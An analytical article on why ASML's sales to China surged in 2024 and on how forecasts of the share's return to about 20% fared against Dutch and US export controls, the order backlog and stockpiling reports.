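# Christophe Fouquet on ASML's surge in China sales and its expected fall under export controls

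## What could ASML sell to China, and what do the percentages measure?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. China was its largest market in 2024. ASML (2025) reported that 41% of its machine sales by value went there, up from 29% in 2023, even though export controls kept its most advanced machines out of the country. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive since April 2024, attributed the surge to ASML filling a backlog of older orders. He expected China's share to return to a more usual level, which the company estimated at around 20% of revenue. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing which machines Chinese customers could still buy and what total each percentage is based on.

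ASML's head of investor relations introduced Fouquet as chief business officer and incoming chief executive on the first-quarter results call on April 17, 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Fouquet succeeded Peter Wennink at the annual meeting a week later. Roger Dassen, chief financial officer under both, gave many of the China figures on the quarterly calls. The 20% forecast appears in a video interview with Dassen that ASML (2024) published with its third-quarter results that October.

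### EUV, DUV and immersion

ASML's machines differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of about 13.5 nanometers, and chipmakers need them for the most advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and less capable family, use light of 193 or 248 nanometers. ASML also counts its 365-nanometer i-line machines as DUV.

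The 193-nanometer machines come in two versions. In a dry machine, light travels from the lens to the wafer through air. In an immersion machine, it travels through a thin layer of very pure water, which lets the lens focus it more finely. Immersion DUV is therefore the best equipment a chipmaker can get without EUV. In 2024, ASML sold 129 immersion machines, which brought in 44% of its machine revenue, and 44 EUV machines, which brought in 38%.

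### The controls, in order of date

ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines to China. In a written question, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, attributed this to American pressure on the Dutch government not to renew the export licenses. They added that Chinese firms could still make advanced chips by combining ASML's older machines with American etching equipment. The Dutch government has given much the same reason for controlling DUV machines, saying that together with technology from other countries they can produce advanced chips with military uses.

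The Dutch government published its first national licensing rule for advanced chipmaking equipment on June 30, 2023, and the rule took effect on September 1. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) presents the rule as country-neutral. The technical annex, in the government gazette Staatscourant (2023), covers EUV and any machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometers or more that can both print features of 45 nanometers or less and line up one pattern on top of another with an error, called overlay, of 1.50 nanometers or less.

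The overlay condition separates newer immersion machines from older ones. ASML confirmed that it would need a license for the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model. Paul van Gerven wrote in *Dutch export limits announced, ASML affected as well* that people expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers.

The refusals did not start at once, because ASML had a license to ship some of these machines during 2023. On January 1, 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked that license for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) puts the price of these machines at €80 million to €90 million each and dates a "formal ban" on exporting them to China to the same day. The legal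 requirement, however, was to hold a license, and it had taken effect four months earlier. January 1 seems to be when the 2023 license stopped covering shipments, and so when China in practice lost access to the newer immersion machines.

The United States restricted older immersion machines before the Netherlands did. On October 17, 2023, it published rules restricting shipments of certain immersion models to what ASML called "a limited number of advanced production facilities." ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) suggests that these models were the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It says that from September 7, 2024, ASML would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to ship them.

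The Dutch requirement is wider on paper, since it applies to every destination outside the EU. But the Government of the Netherlands said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would decide case by case, "so this is not an export ban." ASML called the switch a technical change and expected no effect on its 2024 results. Presumably it expected to get most of the licenses.

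In 2024 ASML could still sell two immersion machines to China, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although some news reports describe these rules as a ban on selling any immersion machine there. At first it needed a license only for sales to the factories covered by the American rule, but from September it needed a Dutch license. The lithography thresholds did not cover dry 193-nanometer machines, 248-nanometer machines or i-line machines. In the October interview Dassen said that "a lot of the China business actually is on immersion." Since the newer models were shut out, most of that must have been the two older ones.

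The United States announced its next round of export controls on December 2, 2024. The rules took effect immediately, though ASML (2024) noted that companies had until December 31 to comply with some of the changes. They added measuring equipment and software to the list of restricted technologies, and more factories, mainly in China, to the list of restricted sites. Euronews (2024) reported that ASML was exempt. But ASML said in a statement quoted by Evertiq (2024) that it could lose immersion sales to the newly listed factories if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment.

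Six weeks later, on January 15, 2025, the Dutch government announced that it would tighten its own rules by requiring licenses for more equipment from April 1. The new rules covered optical and electron-beam tools that find defects of 21 nanometers and below, according to van Gerven's *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025). They added no further lithography machines. ASML's worldwide sales of all measuring and inspection systems came to €646 million in 2024, or 3% of its machine revenue, and the company told reporters that it expected no effect on its business, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* (2025).

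### China's share in 2024

The percentages are regional shares of ASML's system sales, its revenue from machines alone, which it reports each quarter in its presentation to investors. RTÉ (2024) took the first-quarter figure of 49%, then a record, from that presentation. Wennink was still chief executive at the time, though Fouquet joined the call. The second- and third-quarter shares are in ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024), a filing with the American securities regulator, and the fourth-quarter share is in the full-year presentation. The table multiplies these shares by the revenue in ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024* to give China's purchases in euros, which are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

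| Period | System sales | China's share of system sales | China's machine purchases | Total net sales | China's machines as a share of total net sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | €3.97bn | 49% | €1.94bn | €5.29bn | 37% |
| Q2 2024 | €4.76bn | 49% | €2.33bn | €6.24bn | 37% |
| Q3 2024 | €5.93bn | 47% | €2.79bn | €7.47bn | 37% |
| Q4 2024 | €7.12bn | 27% | €1.92bn | €9.26bn | 21% |
| Full year | €21.77bn | 41% | €8.93bn | €28.26bn | 32% |

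The four quarters add up to about €8.98 billion, or 41.3% of the year's system sales, which agrees with ASML's annual figure.

China's share of ASML's system sales is a poor guide to how much China was buying. Chinese customers bought a little over €1.9 billion of machines in both the first and fourth quarters, but their share fell from 49% to 27% because ASML's sales to everyone else more than doubled. The share fell from 47% in the third quarter to 27% in the fourth because China's purchases fell by about 31% while total system sales rose by 20%. If China had bought as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its share would still have fallen to 39%.

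The latest controls do not explain that drop either. ASML was exempt from the American rules of December 2024, and the Dutch rules did not apply until April 2025.

The rise from 2023 to 2024 is more solid, because system sales were nearly flat, at €21.9 billion and then €21.8 billion, while China's purchases grew from about €6.4 billion to €8.9 billion. No EUV machines went to China, so its purchases made up about two-thirds of the roughly €13.5 billion in sales of ASML's other machines, the only part of the range it could buy from.

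These figures count sales by where ASML shipped the machine, so "China" includes factories there that belong to Korean or Taiwanese companies. Heise's *Lithography systems* (2025) attributes the whole 41% to Chinese contract manufacturers such as SMIC, the country's largest, but ASML's breakdown doesn't support that.

### Two bases for one market

The 20% forecast is a share of total net sales, not of system sales alone. Dassen expected China to be "around 20% of our total revenue" in 2025, and in the same answer he used "revenue" for the €30 billion to €35 billion that ASML had forecast for its total net sales. Total net sales include service and upgrades for machines customers already have. These brought in €6.5 billion in 2024, on top of €21.8 billion from machines, according to *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report.

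In the third quarter of 2024, the latest reported quarter when Dassen made the forecast, China bought €2.79 billion of machines. That was 47% of ASML's system sales of €5.9 billion, but about 37% of its total net sales of €7.5 billion. The forecast of 20% was a share of total net sales, so describing it as a fall "from 47% to 20%" mixes the two measures and makes the expected fall look larger than it was.

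The 37% is somewhat too low for a fair comparison because it leaves out what Chinese customers paid for service and upgrades. ASML's quarterly breakdown by region covers only machines, but DiskMFR's *ASML Announces Beijing Repair Center After 2025* gives ASML's total net sales in China for 2024 as €10.195 billion, or 36.1% of its revenue. DiskMFR is a secondary source, though its number fits ASML's own. Subtracting the €8.9 billion of machines leaves about €1.3 billion for service and upgrades, which would be a fifth of ASML's worldwide income from that business. That share is plausible for a country with many ASML machines but no EUV machines.

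If China also accounted for a fifth of service and upgrades in the third quarter, its share of total net sales was about 41%. The like-for-like comparison for full years is 36% in 2024 against a forecast of around 20% in 2025, a fall of about 16 percentage points rather than 27. Part of that fall had already happened by the end of 2024. In the fourth quarter, machines for China made up 21% of total net sales, and adding a fifth of service and upgrades brings China's share to about 25%. That figure is probably a little high, because Dassen had expected EUV upgrades and performance payments, none of them from China, to raise service income in that quarter.

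## Why did Fouquet say China's share had risen so far?

Fouquet gave two explanations. In July 2024 he said that China was investing heavily in mature chips, which chipmakers produce with older processes for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. In January 2025 he said that ASML was working through old orders it had lacked the capacity to fill. Both can be true, because demand for mature chips explains why Chinese companies wanted machines and the backlog explains when they got them. Neither explanation includes the reason outsiders have given most often, that Chinese companies were buying before a ban could stop them.

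### Demand for mature chips

Fouquet gave his explanation on ASML's July results call, in reply to Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen (ASML, 2024). A news article that day had said the US government might impose severe new limits on shipments to China, and Sankar asked how badly this could hurt the company.

Fouquet declined to discuss rumors but said ASML's revenue from China was high because China had made a large part of the investment in mature chips in 2023 and 2024. ASML had told investors in November 2022 that it saw a significant opportunity in that market, and he still believed it. He said the world would keep needing these chips, so the capacity to make them had to come from somewhere, and ASML was "a bit less sensitive on where that capacity may be produced."

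By this argument, if controls stopped Chinese factories from expanding, factories in other countries would need the machines instead, and ASML's total sales would fall by less than its China sales. This holds only if Chinese companies were building capacity the world needed. If they were building too much, or buying machines to keep in reserve, nobody elsewhere would replace the lost orders.

It is also hard to say how much of China's buying was for mature chips. On the call, ASML split its machine sales between logic chips, which process data, and memory chips, which store it, but not between mature and advanced chips. The type of machine doesn't show this either, because a factory can use the same immersion machine to make both kinds.

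### The backlog

By January 2025 Fouquet was attributing the surge to ASML's own shortage of machines. In a video interview published with ASML's annual results, he said the high China revenue came from a backlog from 2022, when "our capacity was not big enough to fulfil the whole market." On the results call he cited "low order fill rates in previous years," according to the transcript from ASML (2025). A fill rate is the share of a customer's orders that ASML delivers in a given period. On the same call, Dassen said the backlog had built up over a longer period, "a number of years" up to and including 2022.

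The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A customer orders 100 machines in year 1 but receives only 50. It gets the other 50 two years later, on top of its new orders. Everyone else takes 150 machines every year.

| Invented example | New orders | Machines delivered | Orders still unfilled | Delivered to everyone else | Customer's share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
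| Year 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Year 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 40% |
| Year 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 25% |

Deliveries to this customer double in year 3 and halve in year 4, while its new orders stay at 50. Anyone looking only at deliveries would wrongly conclude that demand had surged and then collapsed.

A backlog can therefore also explain a sudden fall in China's share. When Sankar asked in January why the share had dropped so sharply in the fourth quarter, Dassen said that export controls were part of the reason for the return to normal, but that the "lion's share" was that ASML had nearly finished working through the backlog.

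Outsiders can check little of this. Dassen told another analyst on the January call that ASML does not break down its orders by customer or region, so the size of the Chinese backlog and the dates of the orders in it are not public. ASML's total backlog did shrink, from around €39 billion in mid-2024 to around €36 billion at the end of the year, but that total includes EUV orders from other countries.

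The shortage itself is easier to believe. Fouquet said in July 2024 that demand for EUV machines had been so strong in 2022 that ASML slowed the introduction of a new model to avoid disrupting deliveries. On the January call, Mehdi Hosseini, an analyst at Susquehanna, also recalled supply constraints stretching the backlog in 2022 and 2023. Neither remark was about China, but if ASML was short of machines for all its customers, it could well have left Chinese orders waiting.

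### Weaker demand outside China

China's share could also rise because other customers bought less. In the invented example, suppose the customer receives 50 machines in year 3, the same as before, while everyone else takes 100 instead of 150. Its share rises from 25% to 33%. If it also receives the 50 old machines that year, its share reaches 50%.

ASML did report weak demand from some of its customers. In a July 2024 video, ASML (2024) forecast that revenue from makers of logic chips would fall slightly that year as they absorbed the capacity they had added in 2023. It fell 17%, to €13.2 billion, while machine sales to memory makers rose 44%, to €8.6 billion. Fouquet did not link the weakness in logic to China's share in that video, but ASML's regional figures allow an estimate of the effect.

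Between 2023 and 2024, machine sales to China rose from about €6.4 billion to €8.9 billion, while sales to everyone else fell from about €15.5 billion to €12.8 billion. The fall in sales elsewhere would alone have raised China's share from 29% to about 33%, and the growth in China's purchases would alone have raised it to about 36%. Together they raised it to 41%, with weak demand elsewhere contributing less than the growth in China's purchases.

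ASML's total net sales to China also rose while those to the rest of the world fell. The technology news site Fudzilla puts sales to China at €7.2 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, which leaves roughly €20 billion and €18 billion for the rest of the world.

Most of the fall in sales outside China was in the kinds of machine that China also bought. EUV sales fell by 9%, or about €0.8 billion, while sales of all other machines to customers outside China fell from roughly €6.5 billion to €4.5 billion. ASML's worldwide sales of these other machines still rose by about 5%, and China accounted for half of those sales in 2023 and two-thirds in 2024.

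This suggests that when other customers took fewer DUV machines, ASML had the capacity to fill the Chinese orders it had left waiting. Dassen also seems to have regarded 2024 as a low year for non-EUV sales outside China. He expected them to grow by about 40% in 2025, which would bring them back to roughly their 2023 level.

### Did Chinese companies stockpile?

Stockpiling means buying machines earlier, or in larger numbers, than production needs because the buyer expects a ban. In April 2024, when China's share first reached 49%, the press reported that Chinese chipmakers had rushed to buy ahead of the limits.

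On ASML's results call in January 2025, Tammy Qiu, an analyst at the bank Berenberg, said Chinese customers seemed to have placed some orders early, perhaps because new American restrictions were coming. She asked whether ASML saw this happening and whether Chinese orders would fall faster as a result. Fouquet was on the call, but Dassen answered. He repeated the backlog explanation and described Chinese orders in the fourth quarter as "healthy" and "relatively normal," with nothing "dramatic or skewed" about them.

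Dassen's answer is evidence against a last-minute rush of orders in late 2024. So is the drop in China's machine purchases that quarter, although new orders take time to appear in deliveries. But Dassen was describing only one quarter's orders, and he did not say why customers had placed the earlier orders for the machines that ASML delivered in 2023 and early 2024.

Fouquet did not attribute the surge to stockpiling when he discussed China on the July 2024 and January 2025 calls. Other people have given that explanation, but much of their evidence shows heavy buying without showing the reason for it.

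The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* quotes Sander Tordoir, an economist at the think tank, on a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands over a few months. Tordoir attributed it to a buying spree at ASML "before the drawbridge gets pulled up," and pointed to ASML's quarterly results as further evidence. But customs officers record when a machine crosses the border, not when the customer ordered it or whether anyone has switched it on. Import figures therefore can't show whether a machine came from the 2022 backlog or was bought to get ahead of export controls.

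*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that most of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 went to China. It also found that Chinese companies were "aggressively acquiring" DUV equipment that export controls barred only some of them from buying. Between 2022 and 2024, every maker of chipmaking equipment the committee examined more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned enterprises.

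ASML's backlog from the 2022 shortage of lithography machines can't explain the last finding, that other equipment makers also came to depend more on the same kind of customer. Some of them may have had backlogs too, but a rise across the whole group suggests that Chinese demand had grown. That growth could have come from factories for mature chips, as Fouquet said in July, or from fear of a ban, and the committee's figures are consistent with either explanation.

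The most direct evidence of stockpiling concerns two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. In September 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), cited the Financial Times in reporting that they had bought enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. Rahmoune (2026), in *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML*, gave the same figure on the same day, so the two articles may well share one source. If the figure is right, these companies bought well ahead of their production needs, and some of China's demand came from memory makers, whose products Fouquet's argument about mature chips did not cover. But the reports came almost two years after the 2024 surge, and some of the machines may have arrived since then.

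### The count of 343 machines

In October 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gave a larger figure, which other outlets repeated. The number comes from an analysis that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft published in September, according to HardverFokusz's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026).

WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) explains that the Centre's figure of 343 counts all the immersion machines delivered to China since 2012. It therefore includes machines that factories have used for years as well as any still in storage. Of these, 270 are the older NXT:1980i and 28 are newer models. WinFuture adds that it is unclear how many of the machines still run.

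Buyers may have hurried to get the newer machines before the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licenses, but some of those machines seem to be in use. Fudzilla reports that China's newest production lines run two of the restricted immersion models, which ASML had shipped before the withdrawal. None of these reports gives a count of idle machines.

The Centre estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, at a total cost of more than €11.6 billion. If so, about two-thirds of all the NXT:1980i machines ever delivered to China arrived in those two years.

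Nobody can confirm these estimates from ASML's published data, as WinFuture notes, but they are consistent with it. Ninety machines would be 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, which fits the House committee's finding that most went to China. The Centre's figures also imply a price of about €65 million per machine. ASML's average for all immersion machines that year was about €74 million, and an older model should cost less. At €65 million each, the 90 machines would account for nearly two-thirds of what China spent on ASML's machines in 2024. The Centre does take a side in the debate, since it wants governments to stop all immersion sales to China.

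### Why both accounts can be true

A backlog explains when ASML delivered machines, but not why customers ordered them or still wanted them two years later. Suppose the customer in the invented example needed only 70 machines for its planned factories and ordered 30 more because it feared a ban. ASML would still have delivered 50 in year 1 and the rest in year 3. Fouquet could truthfully say that the surge came from old orders, even though 30 of the 100 machines were ordered to stockpile.

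Fear of a ban could also affect whether customers kept orders they had already placed. Companies that have waited two years for a machine may no longer need it, and ASML's customers do change their plans. Dassen said in January 2025 that they can always bring deliveries forward or push them back within a year. A Chinese company that no longer needed a machine in 2024 would have had good reason to take it anyway if it thought it might not get another chance. Its purchase would then be stockpiling, even though the order was part of the 2022 backlog.

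The same orders could equally reflect ordinary plans for new factories. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know when each customer ordered, how many orders it canceled or postponed, and how soon it started using the machines, but ASML's regional sales figures don't include this information.

The Centre's estimate for 2025 suggests that old orders were not the only source of Chinese demand. Dassen said in January 2025 that ASML had already worked through much of the backlog. If the backlog had been the main source of demand for the NXT:1980i, deliveries of that model to China should have dropped sharply, but the Centre estimates that they fell by one machine.

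## Did China's share fall to 20% as forecast?

In October 2024 ASML expected China to account for about 20% of its total net sales in 2025, but the share was roughly 29%. The company now expects about 20% in 2026. If the share does fall that far, it will be mainly because ASML is selling far more to customers elsewhere, since Chinese customers are on course to spend nearly as much as in 2025.

The table converts each forecast into euros. For the 2025 forecasts, it uses total net sales of €32.5 billion, the midpoint of the range ASML gave in October 2024. A year later, ASML (2025) expected growth of around 15%, which gives about the same total. For the 2026 forecasts, the table uses the midpoint of ASML's range at each date.

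| Date | Forecast for China | Implied sales to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 20% of 2025 total net sales | €6.5bn | About 29%, or €9.5bn |
| January 2025 | Low 20s for 2025 | €7.2bn (at 22%) | Same |
| July 2025 | About 25% or more for 2025 | €8.1bn or more | Same |
| October 2025 | A significant decline in 2026 | No figure given | Smaller decline likely |
| January 2026 | About 20% of 2026 total net sales | €7.3bn | Year not over |
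| July 2026 | About 20% for 2026 | €8.8bn | Year not over |
| October 2026 | About 20% for 2026 | €8.9bn | Year not over |

The 29% is an estimate, because ASML's 33% figure for 2025 is China's share of system sales and the forecasts were for total net sales. In a video interview published with its annual results, ASML gave total net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, including €8.2 billion for service and upgrades. That leaves €24.5 billion for machines, of which China bought about €8.1 billion. If Chinese customers also spent as much on service and upgrades as in 2024, about €1.3 billion, their total was €9.4 billion, or 29% of net sales. If they again accounted for a fifth of service and upgrade sales, it was €9.7 billion, or 30%. On these estimates, the October 2024 forecast was too low by about 9 percentage points.

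### What ASML expected in October 2024

The forecast implied that ASML's total net sales in China would fall 36%, from about €10.2 billion in 2024 to €6.5 billion.

On the October results call, Dassen attributed it to ASML working through its backlog of Chinese orders and to talk of new export controls, but he declined to say how much each contributed. By January 2025 he was saying the backlog accounted for the "lion's share."

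Dassen gave China Daily (2024) different reasons, saying that China's share would return to a more normal level as ASML met its Chinese customers' needs and other markets recovered.

Accounts differ on who called 20% normal. BNN Bloomberg's *ASML CEO sees slow chip recovery extending well into 2025* (2024) credits the phrase "normal percentage" to Dassen in one sentence but attributes a longer version of the remark to Fouquet in another. One transcript of the call attributes the remark to Dassen. He is the more likely speaker because he had made the forecast and usually handled the China figures. Fouquet was also on the call, and nothing suggests he disagreed.

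### Why the 2025 forecast was too low

ASML forecast total sales of €30 billion to €35 billion for 2025, and the result was within €0.2 billion of the midpoint. But the forecast implied €6.5 billion from China and €26 billion from everyone else, and ASML received about €9.5 billion and €23.2 billion. The extra €3 billion from China made up for a shortfall of nearly the same size elsewhere. Without that extra €3 billion, ASML's total would have been about €29.7 billion, just below the bottom of its range.

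The forecast was wrong mainly because China bought more than expected, and less because sales elsewhere fell short. If sales elsewhere had reached the expected €26 billion and China had still bought €9.5 billion, China's share would have been 27%. If China had bought only the expected €6.5 billion and sales elsewhere had still fallen short, its share would have been 22%.

Other markets recovered, but less than ASML had hoped. Sales outside China grew by about 28%, compared with the 44% that the forecast implied. Fouquet had already cited "the delayed timing of EUV demand" in ASML's *Q3 2024 financial results* (2024) when explaining why the company had lowered its expected profit margin.

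The new controls probably restricted ASML's China sales less than Dassen had allowed for. The American rules of December 2024 exempted ASML, and the Dutch rules of April 2025 added no lithography machines. If ASML lowered its China forecast partly because it feared losing immersion sales, some of that caution was unnecessary.

China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, according to figures Taipei Times (2025) took from ASML's investor presentation. Heise puts third-quarter system sales at almost €5.6 billion, so China bought about €2.3 billion of machines. That quarter doesn't account for the whole forecast error, because China's share was still about 30% in the other three quarters together.

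ASML's management reportedly said on the October 2025 call that the strength of sales in China had surprised it. Dassen told investors that ASML had been in "a very high cycle in China" for the last couple of years and expected "more reasonable business" in 2026. Fouquet said the recent level of business there was "in no way normal." These remarks don't explain why the high sales had lasted a year longer than ASML forecast.

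ASML also repeated its backlog explanation, according to Heise. GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown* (2025) reports that Dassen called the fall expected in 2026 a normalization, not a sign of stockpiling or weakening demand.

### Could old orders explain the sales of 2025?

Old orders probably can't explain much of China's purchasing in 2025. Dassen said in January of that year that ASML had nearly cleared the backlog, yet China's machine purchases for the year fell only about 9%, from €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion.

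ASML also knew what was in its order book when it made the forecast in October 2024. Excluding about €1.3 billion for service and upgrades, the forecast implied about €5.2 billion of machine sales to China. Chinese customers bought €2.9 billion more than that, over a third of their purchases for the year. If the extra had come from orders already due for delivery in 2025, ASML should have included it in the forecast.

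The extra sales could still have come from old orders in two ways. Customers may have brought forward deliveries that ASML had planned for 2026 or later. ASML may also have left some orders out of its forecast because it thought new controls would block them, and then delivered the machines when the controls didn't. Otherwise, the extra sales came from orders placed after October 2024.

The best evidence of new demand is the amount China still had on order at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Dassen said that China made up around 20% of ASML's €38.8 billion backlog. That is about €7.8 billion of undelivered machines, almost as much as China had bought in all of 2025. If ASML had nearly cleared the old orders a year earlier, most of the orders in this backlog must have been placed since then.

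The backlog could still explain the 2024 surge, but ASML had used it to predict that Chinese purchases would fall by more than a third, and they didn't. More of the surge probably came from continuing demand than Fouquet and Dassen had suggested.

### How ASML uses its order book

Dassen based the 2026 forecast on the order book, saying China was about 20% of the backlog "and therefore 20% of our revenue is what we expect." He had made the same connection in October 2024, when he told ASML's interviewer that he expected a "more normalized percentage in our order book and also in our business."

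This method may underestimate sales to China. EUV orders made up €25.5 billion of the backlog at the end of 2025, and customers place some of them years ahead. By July 2026, Fouquet said ASML had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. If customers order DUV machines closer to delivery, China's share of the next year's sales will be higher than its share of the backlog.

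China could not buy EUV machines, and only €13.3 billion of ASML's backlog was for other machines. China's €7.8 billion was a "normal" 20% of all orders, but nearly 60% of the orders for non-EUV machines.

### The forecast for 2026

Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025) quotes Fouquet in October 2025 as expecting total net sales in China "to decline significantly" from their level in 2024 and 2025, but he gave no number. His forecast was about how much China would spend, while the 20% that Dassen gave in January was about China's share of ASML's sales. The two measures have since diverged because ASML's total sales have grown much faster than it expected.

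The table shows ASML's results for 2026 so far. The first- and second-quarter figures come from two video interviews, ASML (2026) from April and ASML (2026) from July. The third- and fourth-quarter figures come from *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) also reports the third-quarter total, a 55% increase from a year earlier.

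| Quarter of 2026 | Total net sales | Service and upgrades | System sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €8.8bn | €2.5bn | €6.3bn |
| Second | €9.3bn | €2.8bn | €6.5bn |
| Third | €11.7bn | €3.3bn | €8.4bn |
| Fourth (forecast) | €14.2bn to €15.2bn | About €3.7bn | €10.5bn to €11.5bn |

ASML raised its sales forecast for the year three times, from €34–39 billion in January to €44–45 billion in October. It kept China's expected share at about 20% throughout, so the sales it expected from China rose from about €7.3 billion to €8.9 billion. In July Dassen acknowledged that the percentage was now "of a higher base" and said that the Chinese market was moving in step with the rest of the world. He said the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips and primarily served China's domestic needs.

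ASML seems to have underestimated Chinese demand two years in a row. This made China's share higher than forecast in 2025, but not in 2026, because ASML had underestimated demand everywhere else too.

The outlook for immersion machines changed in a similar way. Dassen said in April that ASML had started 2026 slowly on these machines because during 2025 it had expected "significantly lower demand," and that this had since reversed. He didn't mention China, but most of ASML's immersion machines had gone there in 2024, so the expected fall in Chinese orders probably contributed to the low forecast. By July ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025.

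### Lower sales to China or higher sales elsewhere?

The next table sets sales to China beside sales elsewhere, using estimates for 2025 and ASML's October forecast for 2026.

| Year | Total net sales to China | Total net sales elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €10.2bn | €18.1bn | 36% |
| 2025 (estimate) | €9.5bn | €23.2bn | 29% |
| 2026 (forecast) | €8.9bn | €35.6bn | 20% |

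China's share would return to 20% mostly because of growth in other countries. Over the two years, sales to China would fall by about 13%, while sales elsewhere would nearly double. If sales elsewhere had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share would have fallen only from 36% to 33%.

ASML attributes most of that growth to investment in AI. In January Fouquet said that data center construction was leading makers of advanced logic and memory chips to order more capacity, especially EUV machines, which China can't buy. By October ASML expected revenue in 2026 to grow by more than 45% from EUV and by about 50% from service and upgrades. The growth in service and upgrades alone would add about €4 billion to total net sales.

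The expected decline in sales to China from 2025 to 2026 is so small that it may not happen. Each percentage point of China's share is worth about €450 million in 2026, so sales wouldn't fall if the share were a little over 21% instead of the forecast "about 20%". Even at exactly 20%, sales to China would exceed the €7.2 billion recorded in 2023.

The third-quarter results show the same effect. AiSeek's *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026), an automated news summary, puts China at 23% of sales, down from 42% a year earlier. The 42% was a share of system sales, so the 23% presumably is too. On that basis, system sales to China fell by about 17%, from €2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about €1.9 billion, while those to everyone else doubled, from about €3.2 billion to €6.4 billion.

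*ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), from another Chinese finance site, 中财网, reports a surge in the same quarter, with revenue from mainland China up 109.5% on the previous three months. Both descriptions can be right. If the increase also refers to machines, China bought only about €0.9 billion of them in the second quarter, or 14% of ASML's system sales, and its purchases then doubled from that unusually low level but were still below those of a year earlier.

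Whether China reaches 20% for the full year depends heavily on the fourth quarter, when ASML expects its largest sales yet. China's machine purchases in the second and third quarters total less than €3 billion. To reach €8.9 billion for the year, including service and upgrades, China would need to make up about 21% to 27% of machine sales in the first and fourth quarters combined, depending on how much it spends on service.

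## What does the surge show about whether the controls work?

Governments introduced the controls to keep China from making advanced chips but left much of the trade in chipmaking machines open. ASML's high China share in 2024 therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls failed. A better test is which machines Chinese companies bought and what those machines can make. The controls kept ASML's best machines out of China, but Chinese companies bought large numbers of older immersion machines, which can help make some advanced chips at a higher cost.

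### What the controls stopped

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the US government counts logic chips as advanced if they belong to the 16- and 14-nanometer generations or newer ones, which have smaller numbers. The definition also covers denser memory chips.

Some American controls apply to the whole of China and ban more than three dozen kinds of tool that chipmakers use only for advanced production. Others bar sales to particular companies or factories, including tools that can make both advanced and older chips. The committee objects that other Chinese companies can legally buy these general-purpose tools and may then pass them on or use them to make more advanced chips than regulators expected.

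ASML's sales fit this pattern. China got no EUV machines, and few of its immersion machines are newer than the NXT:1980i, by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's count. Without the controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more of the newer models.

China's output of AI chips also stayed small. The House committee cited a US government assessment that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. The committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips at home. One outside analysis put Huawei's output at 800,000, which is still less than 6% of the American figure, and many of the American chips were two to four times as powerful.

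Limits on lithography can't fully explain this. The same outside analysis projected that Huawei's output would drop to around 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If memory was the bottleneck, extra lithography machines in Huawei's logic factories would have made little difference.

The committee concluded that the controls had impeded China's advanced production "with some success" but had significant gaps. China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020, while its market share in older chips was rising.

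### How older machines can make advanced chips

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the chipmaker's process but can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometers. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometer light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometers. The finest lines on a "7-nanometer" chip are roughly 20 nanometers wide, so an EUV machine can print them in one exposure but an immersion machine can't.

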